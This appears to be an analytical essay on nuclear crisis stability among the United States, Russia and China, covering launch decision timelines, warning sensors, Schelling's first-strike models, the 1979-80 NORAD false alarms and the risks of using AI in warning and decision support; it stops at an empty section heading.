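# Automated warning and response systems and nuclear crisis stability between the United States, Russia and China

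## Nuclear attack warning and the time to decide

Crisis stability is the condition in which states in a nuclear confrontation have little incentive to strike first, because no side would gain by attacking and no side believes that the other is about to. Strategic stability includes both crisis stability and arms-race stability, which concerns the incentive to build more weapons. Warning affects crisis stability because a government that fears an attack may have only minutes to judge from satellite and radar data whether one has begun. The United States has used computers for this kind of work since the 1950s, and military planners now want to use artificial intelligence (AI) for more of it. Analysts disagree over whether that will make a crisis less dangerous, by giving leaders better information sooner, or more dangerous, by adding errors that nobody has time to catch.

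### Weapons, and when to fire them

The United States, Russia and China can each deliver nuclear warheads from land, submarines and aircraft. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burns its engines for a few minutes, then coasts through space, and its warheads reach another continent about half an hour after launch. American ICBMs sit in underground silos at locations Russia and China know. Russia and China also put some of their ICBMs on trucks, which are harder to find. Submarines at sea are the hardest launchers to find, and they can cut their missiles' flight time roughly in half by approaching an enemy coast. Bombers take hours to arrive and are easy targets on the ground, but unlike ballistic missiles, they can turn back after launch.

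A counterforce attack targets the other side's nuclear forces and their command rather than its cities. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb such an attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Theorists worked out in the 1950s that the more a state stands to lose by waiting, the stronger its reason to strike first. Missiles in silos are especially vulnerable because accurate warheads can destroy them in place.

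A government that detects incoming missiles can launch on warning, firing before the warheads land, or it can ride out the attack and decide after they have exploded. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study of American nuclear command systems, places a third posture between these two, called launch under attack, in which firing starts after the first detonations. Other writers use that phrase for firing before anything has landed. American plans contain elements of all three, according to Hays, and Washington deliberately leaves its adversaries unsure which one it would follow.

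The argument for launching on warning is that a first strike could destroy hundreds of silo missiles and could also kill the president or cut the links that carry his orders. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, wanted to abolish the practice but accepted that a fast procedure matters a great deal while those weaknesses last. The argument against is that the warning may be false. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports critics' view that a president who could not launch so quickly would necessarily have time to wait for less ambiguous information. Some officials in the Carter administration thought similarly, and a critique from those years, published by the National Security Archive (2019), grants that a president could decide within a few minutes but objects to a policy that would require it.

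In practice the American military has tended to favour a quick response. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who recalled that official policy assumed the country would absorb the first wave, but the people running operations never accepted this. They built procedures that pushed the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived.

### From satellite to silo

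Much of what the public knows about the American procedure comes from former officers and from analysts who have interviewed them. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the procedure in detail. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado; to Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning crews then have three minutes, by Blair's account, to make a preliminary judgement on whether North America is under nuclear attack. They get regular practice, because nearly every day someone launches a missile or space rocket that they need to assess.

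If the crews are confident enough in the threat, officers set up a conference call. General Robert Kehler, a former commander of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the call normally widens by rank, from specialists to senior commanders and finally to the president. In a massive surprise attack, the officers would probably bring in the president immediately. Blair writes that in exercises and real missile alerts, notification often failed to reach the president's key advisers in time, and that sometimes none of them joined the call.

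Meanwhile, the missiles come within view of five large radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. The radars have a range of about 3,000 miles and could detect an ICBM roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it came from. Their tracking data give the crews a firmer estimate of where the warheads will land.

The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the prepared strike options. A military aide carries a copy of the options in a briefcase known as the football. Blair says this briefing may shrink to 30 seconds. The president needs nobody's consent. He can pick a prepared option, ask for a new one if there is time, or wait. If he orders a strike, he proves his identity with a code from a card, and the Pentagon sends an encrypted message of about 150 characters with the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the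 weapons.

Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes in their own safes. Five two-officer crews together control a squadron of 50 silo missiles, and they turn their keys at the appointed time. Two crews are enough to launch, so the missiles could still launch if the other three refused. Silo missiles could leave as little as two minutes after the order arrives. Submarine missiles take 12 minutes according to NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit) and about 15 according to Knight-Boyle.

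### The minute-by-minute budget

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) estimated when each of these steps would occur after a Russian missile launch. The middle column below follows his estimates; the United States publishes no official schedule. The right-hand column is calculated, not taken from a published timeline. It uses figures from Blair's 2018 article, which gives a 15-minute flight for a missile fired from a nearby submarine, a 30-second briefing, and a limit of five minutes between the president's order and the last silo launch. It also assumes that officers reach the president in one minute.

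| Step | ICBM from Russia (minutes after launch) | Submarine missile from close in (minutes after launch) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Crews assess the threat | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| Officers reach the president | 4–9 | 4–5 |
| Strategic Command briefs him | 9–10 | 5–5½ |
| **The president decides** | **10–17** | **5½–10** |
| The order goes out and silo missiles leave | 17–27 | 10–15 |
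| First warheads land | 27–30 | 15 |

So the president has about seven minutes to decide in the first case and four and a half in the second, the submarine case. If officers need five minutes to find him, as they do in the middle column, the second figure falls to 30 seconds. The last step may also take longer than the five minutes assumed. A 1975 report from the think tank RAND, released by the National Security Archive, put the time between a president's decision and the missiles' arrival at high altitude at about seven minutes, which would leave him two and a half minutes to decide in the submarine case.

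Other estimates for the intercontinental case are both higher and lower. Knight-Boyle reports an expert figure of less than ten minutes. Blair's 2018 article describes a president under pressure to decide in six minutes or less, and Ronald Reagan also gave six minutes in his memoirs. An NTI timeline allows two to three minutes at best. These estimates all depend on how long they assume the people who act before and after the president will take, and nobody has carried out the procedure in a real attack. I would not rely on any single estimate, but all of them are under 15 minutes.

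*Trump and the Nuclear Codes* (2017) traces the whole timetable for a launch decision to the Cold War aim of launching land-based missiles before an attack could reach them. In Blair's timeline, American submarines do not begin firing until minute 35 to 40, after Russian warheads have started to explode on American soil, and bombers start releasing their weapons eight to twelve hours after the Russian launch. A president who did not try to save the silo missiles would still have the submarines, provided that he or a successor survived and could get a message to them. Blair therefore proposes eliminating the silo missiles, ending plans to launch on warning, and spending the money on command links that can survive an attack.

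### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

American procedure calls for warning from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, in practice infrared satellites and ground radars. Officers call this dual phenomenology. It helps because different things cause false alarms in each system. Sunlight glinting off high cloud can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it gives no radar echo. Radar can pick up orbiting debris, which has no burning engine for the satellites to detect.

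Requiring two sensors to agree reduces the risk of a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting an attack on a given day, and that the errors are independent. The chance that both do so on the same day is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. But strictly requiring agreement also raises the risk of missing a real attack. If each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of failing to detect one, the chance that the attack goes unconfirmed rises to 1 − 0.99², or about 2 per cent. The one in a million figure also does not hold if the errors have a common cause, such as a fault in a computer that handles both streams of data, or an intruder in the network.

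Confirmation from a second sensor also takes time, and the rule requiring it is weaker than it sounds. In Blair's timeline, the president is already on the call by minute 9, but the radars don't confirm the attack until between minutes 10 and 15. Hays thinks satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president, and Knight-Boyle notes that the president could order a launch before the ground systems report. Coverage is also uneven because the United States has closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, which Hays notes leaves it more exposed to missiles from that direction. Even when both sensors agree, they show only that missiles are on their way, not whether the warheads are nuclear or conventional.

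### Russia, China and the three arsenals

Far less is public about Russia and China. Russia's published nuclear doctrine gives the decision to the president. By most accounts, a communications briefcase links him with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, but outsiders do not know whether either must concur. China's defence white papers put its nuclear forces under the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, which Xi Jinping chairs, but do not specify whether he could order a launch alone. Custody of the warheads is a further check in China. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) believe that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, and that Xi's purge of military leaders makes a peacetime handover to the forces unlikely.

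The numbers below are 2026 estimates from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a tally they have since updated.

| | Military stockpile | Deployed part of the stockpile | Total with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 34 | 620 |

The American stockpile figure is the firmest of the three because Washington declassified its count in 2024. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 in March 2026, but keeps its own estimate closer to 4,400. It also notes that the New START treaty, which had obliged Washington and Moscow to declare their deployed strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, so the estimates are now based on less evidence. The same small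 group of researchers produces most of the public figures, so agreement between their publications is not independent confirmation.

The number of warheads ready to launch matters more for decision time than the total number. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China currently could not launch most of its arsenal within half an hour, but it is building an early-warning system and moving towards a launch-on-warning posture.

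### Detecting, advising and launching

Automation can enter the sequence at three points. One is detection, a long-established use, in which software turns sensor readings into a report that a missile is flying and a prediction of where it will land. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's American early-warning systems as semi-automated, in that software helps to detect and track launches and human operators interpret the results. When automated detection fails, it produces a false alarm or misses an attack, and people still have a chance to question the result.

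Decision-support software uses such reports to advise a person, who still makes the decision. It may rank threats, predict what an adversary will do next or propose a response. Its particular danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and to overlook what it has not flagged.

An automated launch system would commit nuclear weapons without a person deciding to do so at the time. A computer that loads target data into a missile after the president's order is not such a system, because a person has already made the choice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American general, considers automated launch authority among the gravest risks but relatively easy to prohibit. He finds advisory uses harder to deal with, partly because leaders may not know that AI has shaped the assessments they receive.

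When an automated system only advises, the degree of human control depends on how much time the president has to decide. A president with two days can ask where a recommendation came from and request the raw data, but one with four and a half minutes can do little more than accept or reject it.

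## The 1950s and 1960s: surprise attack and the theory of crisis stability

In the 1950s, when the American nuclear force consisted mostly of bombers on known airfields, American analysts first studied in detail the danger of losing such forces to a surprise attack. Several of these analysts worked at RAND, which advised the US Air Force, and the idea of crisis stability comes largely from their writings.

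### Vulnerable bombers

Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, because a large stock of bombs does not deter an enemy who can destroy them on the ground. He was disagreeing with the many Western politicians and commentators who thought in the late 1950s that nuclear war had become close to impossible because each side could destroy the other.

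The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Even if the bombers sat at ten separate sites in extremely strong shelters, he put the chance of any one surviving the attack aimed at it at about one in a million. Costs also favoured the attacker. A squadron of heavy bombers and its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a single $16 million missile might destroy the squadron if it had no other protection. Allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker still had a cost advantage of about ten to one. Bases near the Soviet Union were more vulnerable, since the Soviets could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power there as at intercontinental range.

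Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive an attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets. Different weapons failed at different hurdles. Missile submarines, for example, were good at surviving but might never receive the order.

Wohlstetter argued that Soviet leaders would not have to be reckless to strike first. They might judge that not striking was the greater risk if they were losing a smaller war, facing revolt in Eastern Europe or expecting an American attack. The worst case was a situation where each side could destroy the other's forces by striking first. He compared it to a gun duel in a Western, where a man who waits has little hope of surviving.

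### When striking first looks better

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed that duel in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same thing.

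In a simplified version of the calculation, a state loses nothing if there is peace, *a* if it strikes first, and *b* if it is struck first, where *b* is larger than *a*. Let *p* be the probability that the other side will attack if the state waits. Waiting then has an expected loss of *p* × *b*, while striking first has a certain loss of *a*. Striking first therefore has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *a*/*b*.

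| Cost of being struck first (*b*) | Cost of striking first (*a*) | First-strike advantage (*b* − *a*) | Striking looks better once *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 0.95 |

A leader in the first row would strike even if he thought an attack slightly less likely than not. In the third row, he would wait until he was almost sure. Striking is far worse than peace in every row, and he would do it only because he expected waiting to be worse still. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two losses, so multiplying both by ten leaves it unchanged, and making nuclear war more terrible for everyone does not by itself make a crisis safer.

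Schelling expressed the condition as a comparison of two mistakes. A state that wrongly attacks loses *a*, while one that wrongly waits loses an extra *b* − *a* from being hit first. A state should hold back as long as the odds of an attack, *p*/(1 − *p*), are lower than the ratio of the first loss to the second, *a*/(*b* − *a*). Rearranging this inequality gives *p* < *a*/*b*, the same threshold.

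Forces that can survive an attack raise the threshold in two ways. If the other side's weapons are safe, it will retaliate in strength, which raises *a*. If a state's own weapons are safe, an attacker cannot disarm it, which lowers *b*. Each side therefore has a reason to want its enemy's weapons to be safe. Schelling accepted that the US Navy had to look for ways to find Soviet missile submarines, in case the Soviets discovered such a method first, but he thought Americans should perhaps hope that none existed.

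Schelling also showed that larger arsenals could make a first strike harder. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying one on the ground. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker must fire just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, or more than two for each target. If it starts with 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400, or more than three for each target. Schelling called this example too simplified to be a strong argument for an arms race. The example also assumes one warhead per missile, and the attacker's task became easier once a single missile could carry several.

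### Whether fear feeds on itself

Schelling asked whether two frightened but rational opponents would reason their way into war, each growing more afraid by thinking about the other's fear. They do not in his first model, where he assigned each side a value of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for being the victim of one, and 0 for simultaneous attack. He also gave each side a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake.

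When that chance is 0.2 on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. When it is 0.8, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. As long as the chance is below 0.5 on both sides, thinking about the other side's fear adds nothing to the danger. If it is above 0.5 on even one side, both attack.

The spiral appears when Schelling changes his assumption about how people respond to danger. If the householder's nervousness makes him more likely to shoot, the burglar has more to fear and gets nervous too. A government can behave the same way even if nobody in it panics, because it depends on a warning system that makes mistakes.

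### What a warning system adds

Warning makes a surprise attack less rewarding. If bombers can take off before the missiles land, the attacker hits empty runways, and a state in the first row of the table might move to the second or third. But a false alarm raises *p*. If a leader normally puts the chance of attack at 1 per cent and an alarm persuades him that it is 70 per cent, he is over the threshold in the first two rows but not in the third, where survivable forces would let him wait even though he believed the alarm.

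Schelling modelled the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms as a choice of how sensitive to make the warning system. A government that fears an attack makes its system more sensitive and accepts more false alarms. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its opponent more reason to fear an attack and do the same. Each side's choice is sensible given the other's, but both end up in greater danger.

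In the symmetrical version of the model, the best bargain is for both sides to have no warning system at all, because then neither can attack on a false alarm. This works only if a successful surprise attack is worth less to the attacker than peace. Otherwise, the potential victim needs some warning to deter an attack. The bargain would also be very hard to verify, because inspecting a radar would not show how long its owners would wait to be sure of an attack before responding. Schelling suggested that the richer side might instead pay to improve the other's alert system. This would not always help, because in his model some technical improvements lead both sides to choose settings with more false alarms.

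A warning is less dangerous if the response can be reversed. Wohlstetter described a procedure that the US Air Force called "fail-safe". If a warning was serious but uncertain, bombers took off and flew towards their targets, then turned back unless they received an order to continue. If the alarm was false and a radio failed, the crew still went home. Had bombers instead carried on unless recalled, one crew that missed the message could have started a war. Suppose that 500 bombers took off and each had a one in 1,000 chance of missing its recall. The chance that at least one would fly on is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. Over five such alarms, it rises to about 92 per cent.

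Missiles had no equivalent. Wohlstetter thought that any method of recalling or diverting a missile in flight would itself risk electronic or mechanical failure, so leaders would have to wait for much clearer evidence before launching. A government could act on an uncertain warning to protect its bombers, but it could only fire a fixed missile or leave it where it was.

Getting bombers into the air protected them for only a limited time, however, because fuel runs out and crews tire. An enemy could wait for the alert to end. Schelling saw that this might tempt the side on alert to strike while its force was still ready. He recommended alert measures that a country could sustain for days, even if they gave less protection at their peak. He also recommended planning in advance what to demand of the other side during that time.

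### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960 NORAD's radar at Thule in Greenland indicated a massive Soviet nuclear attack, with a reported certainty of 99.9 per cent (Wright 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*). *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* (Gulf News) reports that the radar showed dozens of incoming missiles and that NORAD went to its highest alert level. Officials later worked out that the radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. The National Security Archive lists these "echoes from the moon" among the earliest false warnings.

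This was an early demonstration of the problem in Schelling's model. The United States had built the radar to gain time to respond to an attack, and so to make a surprise attack less attractive. But the radar's figure of 99.9 per cent, taken at face value, exceeded all three thresholds in the table, including the one for a state with almost nothing to gain by striking first. The figure depended on assumptions that evidently did not account for the moon. A leader needed to know how likely an attack was given the warning and everything else he knew, including how new the radar was. The infrared satellites that might have contradicted the radar did not enter regular service until the 1970s.

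### Slower forces, and proof of innocence

In his 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argued that an accident causes a war only if someone decides to respond to it by attacking, and that governments should therefore look for ways to make that decision less hurried. In *Daedalus* that year, Schelling (1960) described a new approach to arms control, which accepted that both sides would keep the ability to retaliate and tried to make their forces more secure, less prone to accidents and under less pressure to strike quickly.

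Schelling developed the approach with Morton Halperin in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). The book's premise was that military technology had a large effect on the likelihood of war, and that both superpowers were "to some extent trapped by our military technology". *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin 2026), a critical history of these ideas, notes that Schelling and Halperin's book circulated widely in the incoming Kennedy administration.

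Halperin explained the danger of fast, vulnerable forces in a talk covered by The Harvard Crimson's *Necessity of First Strike Increases Threat* (1961). Suppose country A suffers what looks like an attack by country B. Even if A knows that it was an accident, it may still have to act as if it did not know, because B will probably expect A to retaliate and will attack to prevent it. Halperin proposed that both countries have invulnerable forces that react slowly, and that each know the other could also safely wait. He thought this was probably safer than total disarmament.

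Communication could help, but only if the other side had a reason to believe what it heard. Schelling discussed a scenario from Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, in which meteors appear on Soviet radar and Soviet bombers take off. American bombers also take off, and when the two fleets detect each other over the Arctic, each side concludes that the attack is real. Both governments would want to recall their bombers, but neither could safely do so without evidence that the other was doing the same, and they would have at most a few hours to arrange it. Schelling concluded that they needed to set up a way to provide that evidence beforehand. He distinguished this from ordinary arms inspection, which tries to catch a government that is hiding something, because here the government wants to prove the truth.

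### Would a leader actually strike?

In the *a*/*b* calculation, a leader can only strike or wait. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, modeled crises as games and found that some remain completely stable even though striking first has an advantage. They are stable because leaders who can still back down don't have to choose between attacking and waiting to be attacked.

Adding a third option, backing down, to the middle row of the table shows this. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that backing down reliably ends the crisis with a loss of 20. Standing firm has an expected loss of 100 × *p*, so backing down is better once *p* passes 0.20. Backing down is also better than striking, which has a loss of 60, however high *p* goes. A leader would therefore back down long before *p* reached 0.60, where striking becomes better than standing firm. If the other side understands this,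 it has less reason to fear an attack.

Powell's objection is sound, but only if leaders can back down and believe that doing so would prevent an attack. They might have lost control, for instance if a subordinate had fired without permission, or they might think war had become unavoidable. Suppose the leader in the example expects the enemy to attack with probability *q* even after he concedes. His expected loss from backing down is then 20 + 100 × *q*, which is more than the 60 for striking once *q* exceeds 0.40. A warning of missiles already in flight is an extreme case, because no concession can bring them back. The leader must choose between launching on warning and riding out the attack, and launching on a false alarm would start the war.

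Some of the same theorists also wanted to exploit the risk of losing control. In July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, Schelling sent President Kennedy a paper arguing that any use of nuclear weapons there should aim primarily to raise the risk for the Soviet leadership and only secondarily to destroy targets. Gavin points out that Soviet leaders might have mistaken such a signal for the start of a general attack. He finds it hard to reconcile this advice with a theory that treats such a mistake as the main danger.

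Gavin also objects on historical grounds. The theorists often had in mind the outbreak of war in 1914 and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* (1966), reprinted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), Schelling described the mobilisation of 1914 as a mechanism of railways and reserve armies that was hard and even dangerous to stop once started. Gavin replies that most historians now see that war as the result of deliberate political choices. Pearl Harbor surprised the Americans tactically, but both governments already understood that American demands on Japan had made war very likely. He considers true surprise attacks, unconnected to any political dispute, extremely rare.

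This weakens the claim that military technology is a main cause of war. It weakens the threshold argument less, because the threshold takes the probability of attack as given, whatever the source of the fear. A political crisis can raise *p* as easily as a radar can, and it makes a false alarm more believable. The historical cases also predate missiles that cross the world in half an hour, so they are weak evidence about how leaders would behave with so little time.

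### The 1990 definition

The United States and Soviet Union put the theory into an official text at the end of the Cold War. In their *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* of 1 June 1990, they said they would ensure strategic stability by seeking agreements that "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and set an appropriate relationship between offensive and defensive weapons. Survivability raises the threshold, as Schelling's work implied. Defences belong in the definition because a state that could shoot down a weakened retaliation would suffer less if it struck first, which lowers *a*.

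Later official usage was looser. In their *Joint Statement on Principles of Strategic Stability* (2000), the United States and Russia paired strategic stability with international security in general and called the capability for deterrence a key aspect of stability. Schelling recalled in 2013 that in the early days "we all knew what was meant by stability". Gavin doubts this because the first strategists came from different disciplines and used the word differently. He also quotes the nuclear policy scholar James Acton, who complained that supporters of strategic stability had never agreed on a definition and that some offered none.

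The ambiguity matters when governments judge a treaty. In Schelling's example, cutting each side from 800 missiles to 200 would reduce the number of weapons but make a successful first strike easier. Two officials could agree on every fact about such a treaty and still disagree about whether it strengthened or weakened strategic stability.

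## 1979 and 1980: false alarms in American warning computers

In the early 1960s, American radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. Infrared satellites increased that to between 25 and 30 minutes in the early 1970s, and in 1972 NORAD began to link its sensors into a single computer network inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) documents how this network produced false reports of Soviet attacks in November 1979 and in May and June 1980. Each time, the error arose in the computers that handled data from the satellites and radars, which had detected no attack.

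Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained to President Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) why the military relied on these computers. Missiles flew so fast that only a partly automated system could combine data from many sensors in time for a decision. Bombers had also come to depend on warning. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and silo missiles from Omaha, had kept some armed bombers in the air. By 1980 they waited on the ground, so crews had to start moving before anyone knew whether a warning was true. Brown wrote that SAC therefore had to raise the bombers' alert status at any sign of missiles, however unlikely.

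### From the sensors to the command posts

The network, known as 427M, had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by GAO, Congress's auditors. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told NORAD to use the military's standard command computers, which were not designed to process live data. NORAD was spending nearly $3 million a year to make the standard software process it. The Air Force accepted the system in September 1979, although GAO had already reported deficiencies in it.

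Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes four command posts: NORAD, SAC, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland. All four received data directly from the satellites and from the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. The other sensors, including the northern radars that would track ICBMs, sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and sent the results to the other three posts. An officer at SAC or the Pentagon therefore had one display fed directly by the satellites and coastal radars and another fed by NORAD's computers.

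NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to check that its lines to them were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles.

### Three levels of conference

When the data suggested a threat, or were merely ambiguous, the command posts held a conference call. A missile display conference brought together the duty officers to evaluate what the sensors had detected. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and began steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would bring in the president. Hart and Goldwater reported these totals:

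| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Together, the two kinds of missile display conference averaged about four a day in 1979 and twelve a day in the first half of 1980. The senators did not explain the increase. Most of these conferences were not false alarms in any serious sense. Natural infrared signals set off some, and NORAD held others when it repositioned or adjusted a sensor. The senators called the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, which Schelling had modelled, a continuing problem.

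The routine totals leave out faults in the computers and communications equipment. NORAD did not record these faults before June 1980, and its spokesmen could tell the senators only that they might happen two or three times a year. Any estimate of how often warning systems fail that is based on the table therefore omits the kind of failure that caused the best-known alarms.

The four threat assessment conferences had different causes. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon reported a submarine-launched missile off the coast. Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the conference call at four in the morning. He found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). Hart and Goldwater attributed the alarm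 to a rocket body falling out of orbit. Two days after the alarm, however, Odom had written in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that further investigation made a falling object look less probable, and that the software should have been able to tell one from a missile.

The conference of 15 March 1980 followed a Soviet training launch of four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands. The projected path of one missile seemed to include part of the United States. The other two conferences, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, followed errors inside NORAD's system.

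### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, the 427M computers were running a test with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulated missiles appeared at the same time on the live screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwards Brown's account of what happened next.

NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine missiles approaching, according to Brown. A later posting by the National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400 missiles. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false and began the procedures for a mass raid, while an officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. In less than 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the direct sensor data did not match the warning. The satellites and radars were all working, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected no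 submarine missiles. NORAD's staff also began to find inconsistencies after about a minute. Brown wrote that the conference conclusively rejected the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm.

The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives slightly different times, with the test data running for three minutes and NORAD taking eight to declare that no attack was under way. By either account, NORAD took a long time compared with an attack by a nearby submarine, in which the president might have to start deciding after five and a half minutes.

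Ten fighters took off during the alarm, as did the airborne command post from which the president could direct a nuclear war, though neither he nor Brown was on board. Accounts disagree about the nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered any nuclear force to a higher alert. His memo was written much closer to the event, and it was secret, so he was not trying to reassure the public. But he did want to show that the system had worked, and Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, complained that the memo was an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" that left nobody able to tell what had happened. Carter wrote on it that this was "a serious mistake" and that someone should have told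 him immediately. Both comments are in *National Security Policy*, a collection from the State Department's Office of the Historian.

Nobody fully established how the simulation reached the live screens. Press reports blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive considers this a distortion, because the software was already running as a test. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. They had previously asked for a separate computer for tests, and their superiors had refused for lack of funds.

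### 3 and 6 June 1980

The next fault first appeared on 28 May 1980, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the reserve centre's screen showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody took alert measures, and NORAD began a technical investigation. The fault recurred six days later and lasted about half an hour.

The timeline below draws on three sources: a chronology by a NORAD officer in *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980); Brown's report to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980); and a later reconstruction, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). The sources conflict on some details. All times are local to Washington.

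| 3 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | SAC's screen has cleared; crews shut down engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
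| 2:39 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference; its screen then shows 220 ICBMs, all of which have supposedly landed |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

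The president's airborne command post also taxied into position, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown, but this time an officer held it on the ground.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and they differed from post to post. The Pentagon duty officer nevertheless called the threat assessment conference. The senators said this was done to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction calls this explanation too generous, because NORAD had called the information false nine minutes earlier. The conference also set off automatic precautions, including the takeoff of the Pacific command plane, which stayed in the air for several hours.

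NORAD then installed a software trap and returned its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the error and catch it. On the afternoon of 6 June the false numbers returned, and the trap did not stop them. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed 6 missiles, and the reserve centre's showed 2,020. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. The Pentagon called a missile display conference after two minutes and closed it two minutes later, after NORAD reported no confidence in the warning. SAC took another 13 minutes to end its alert. The GAO auditors counted this as a fifth threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, put it below that level.

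### How zeros became missiles

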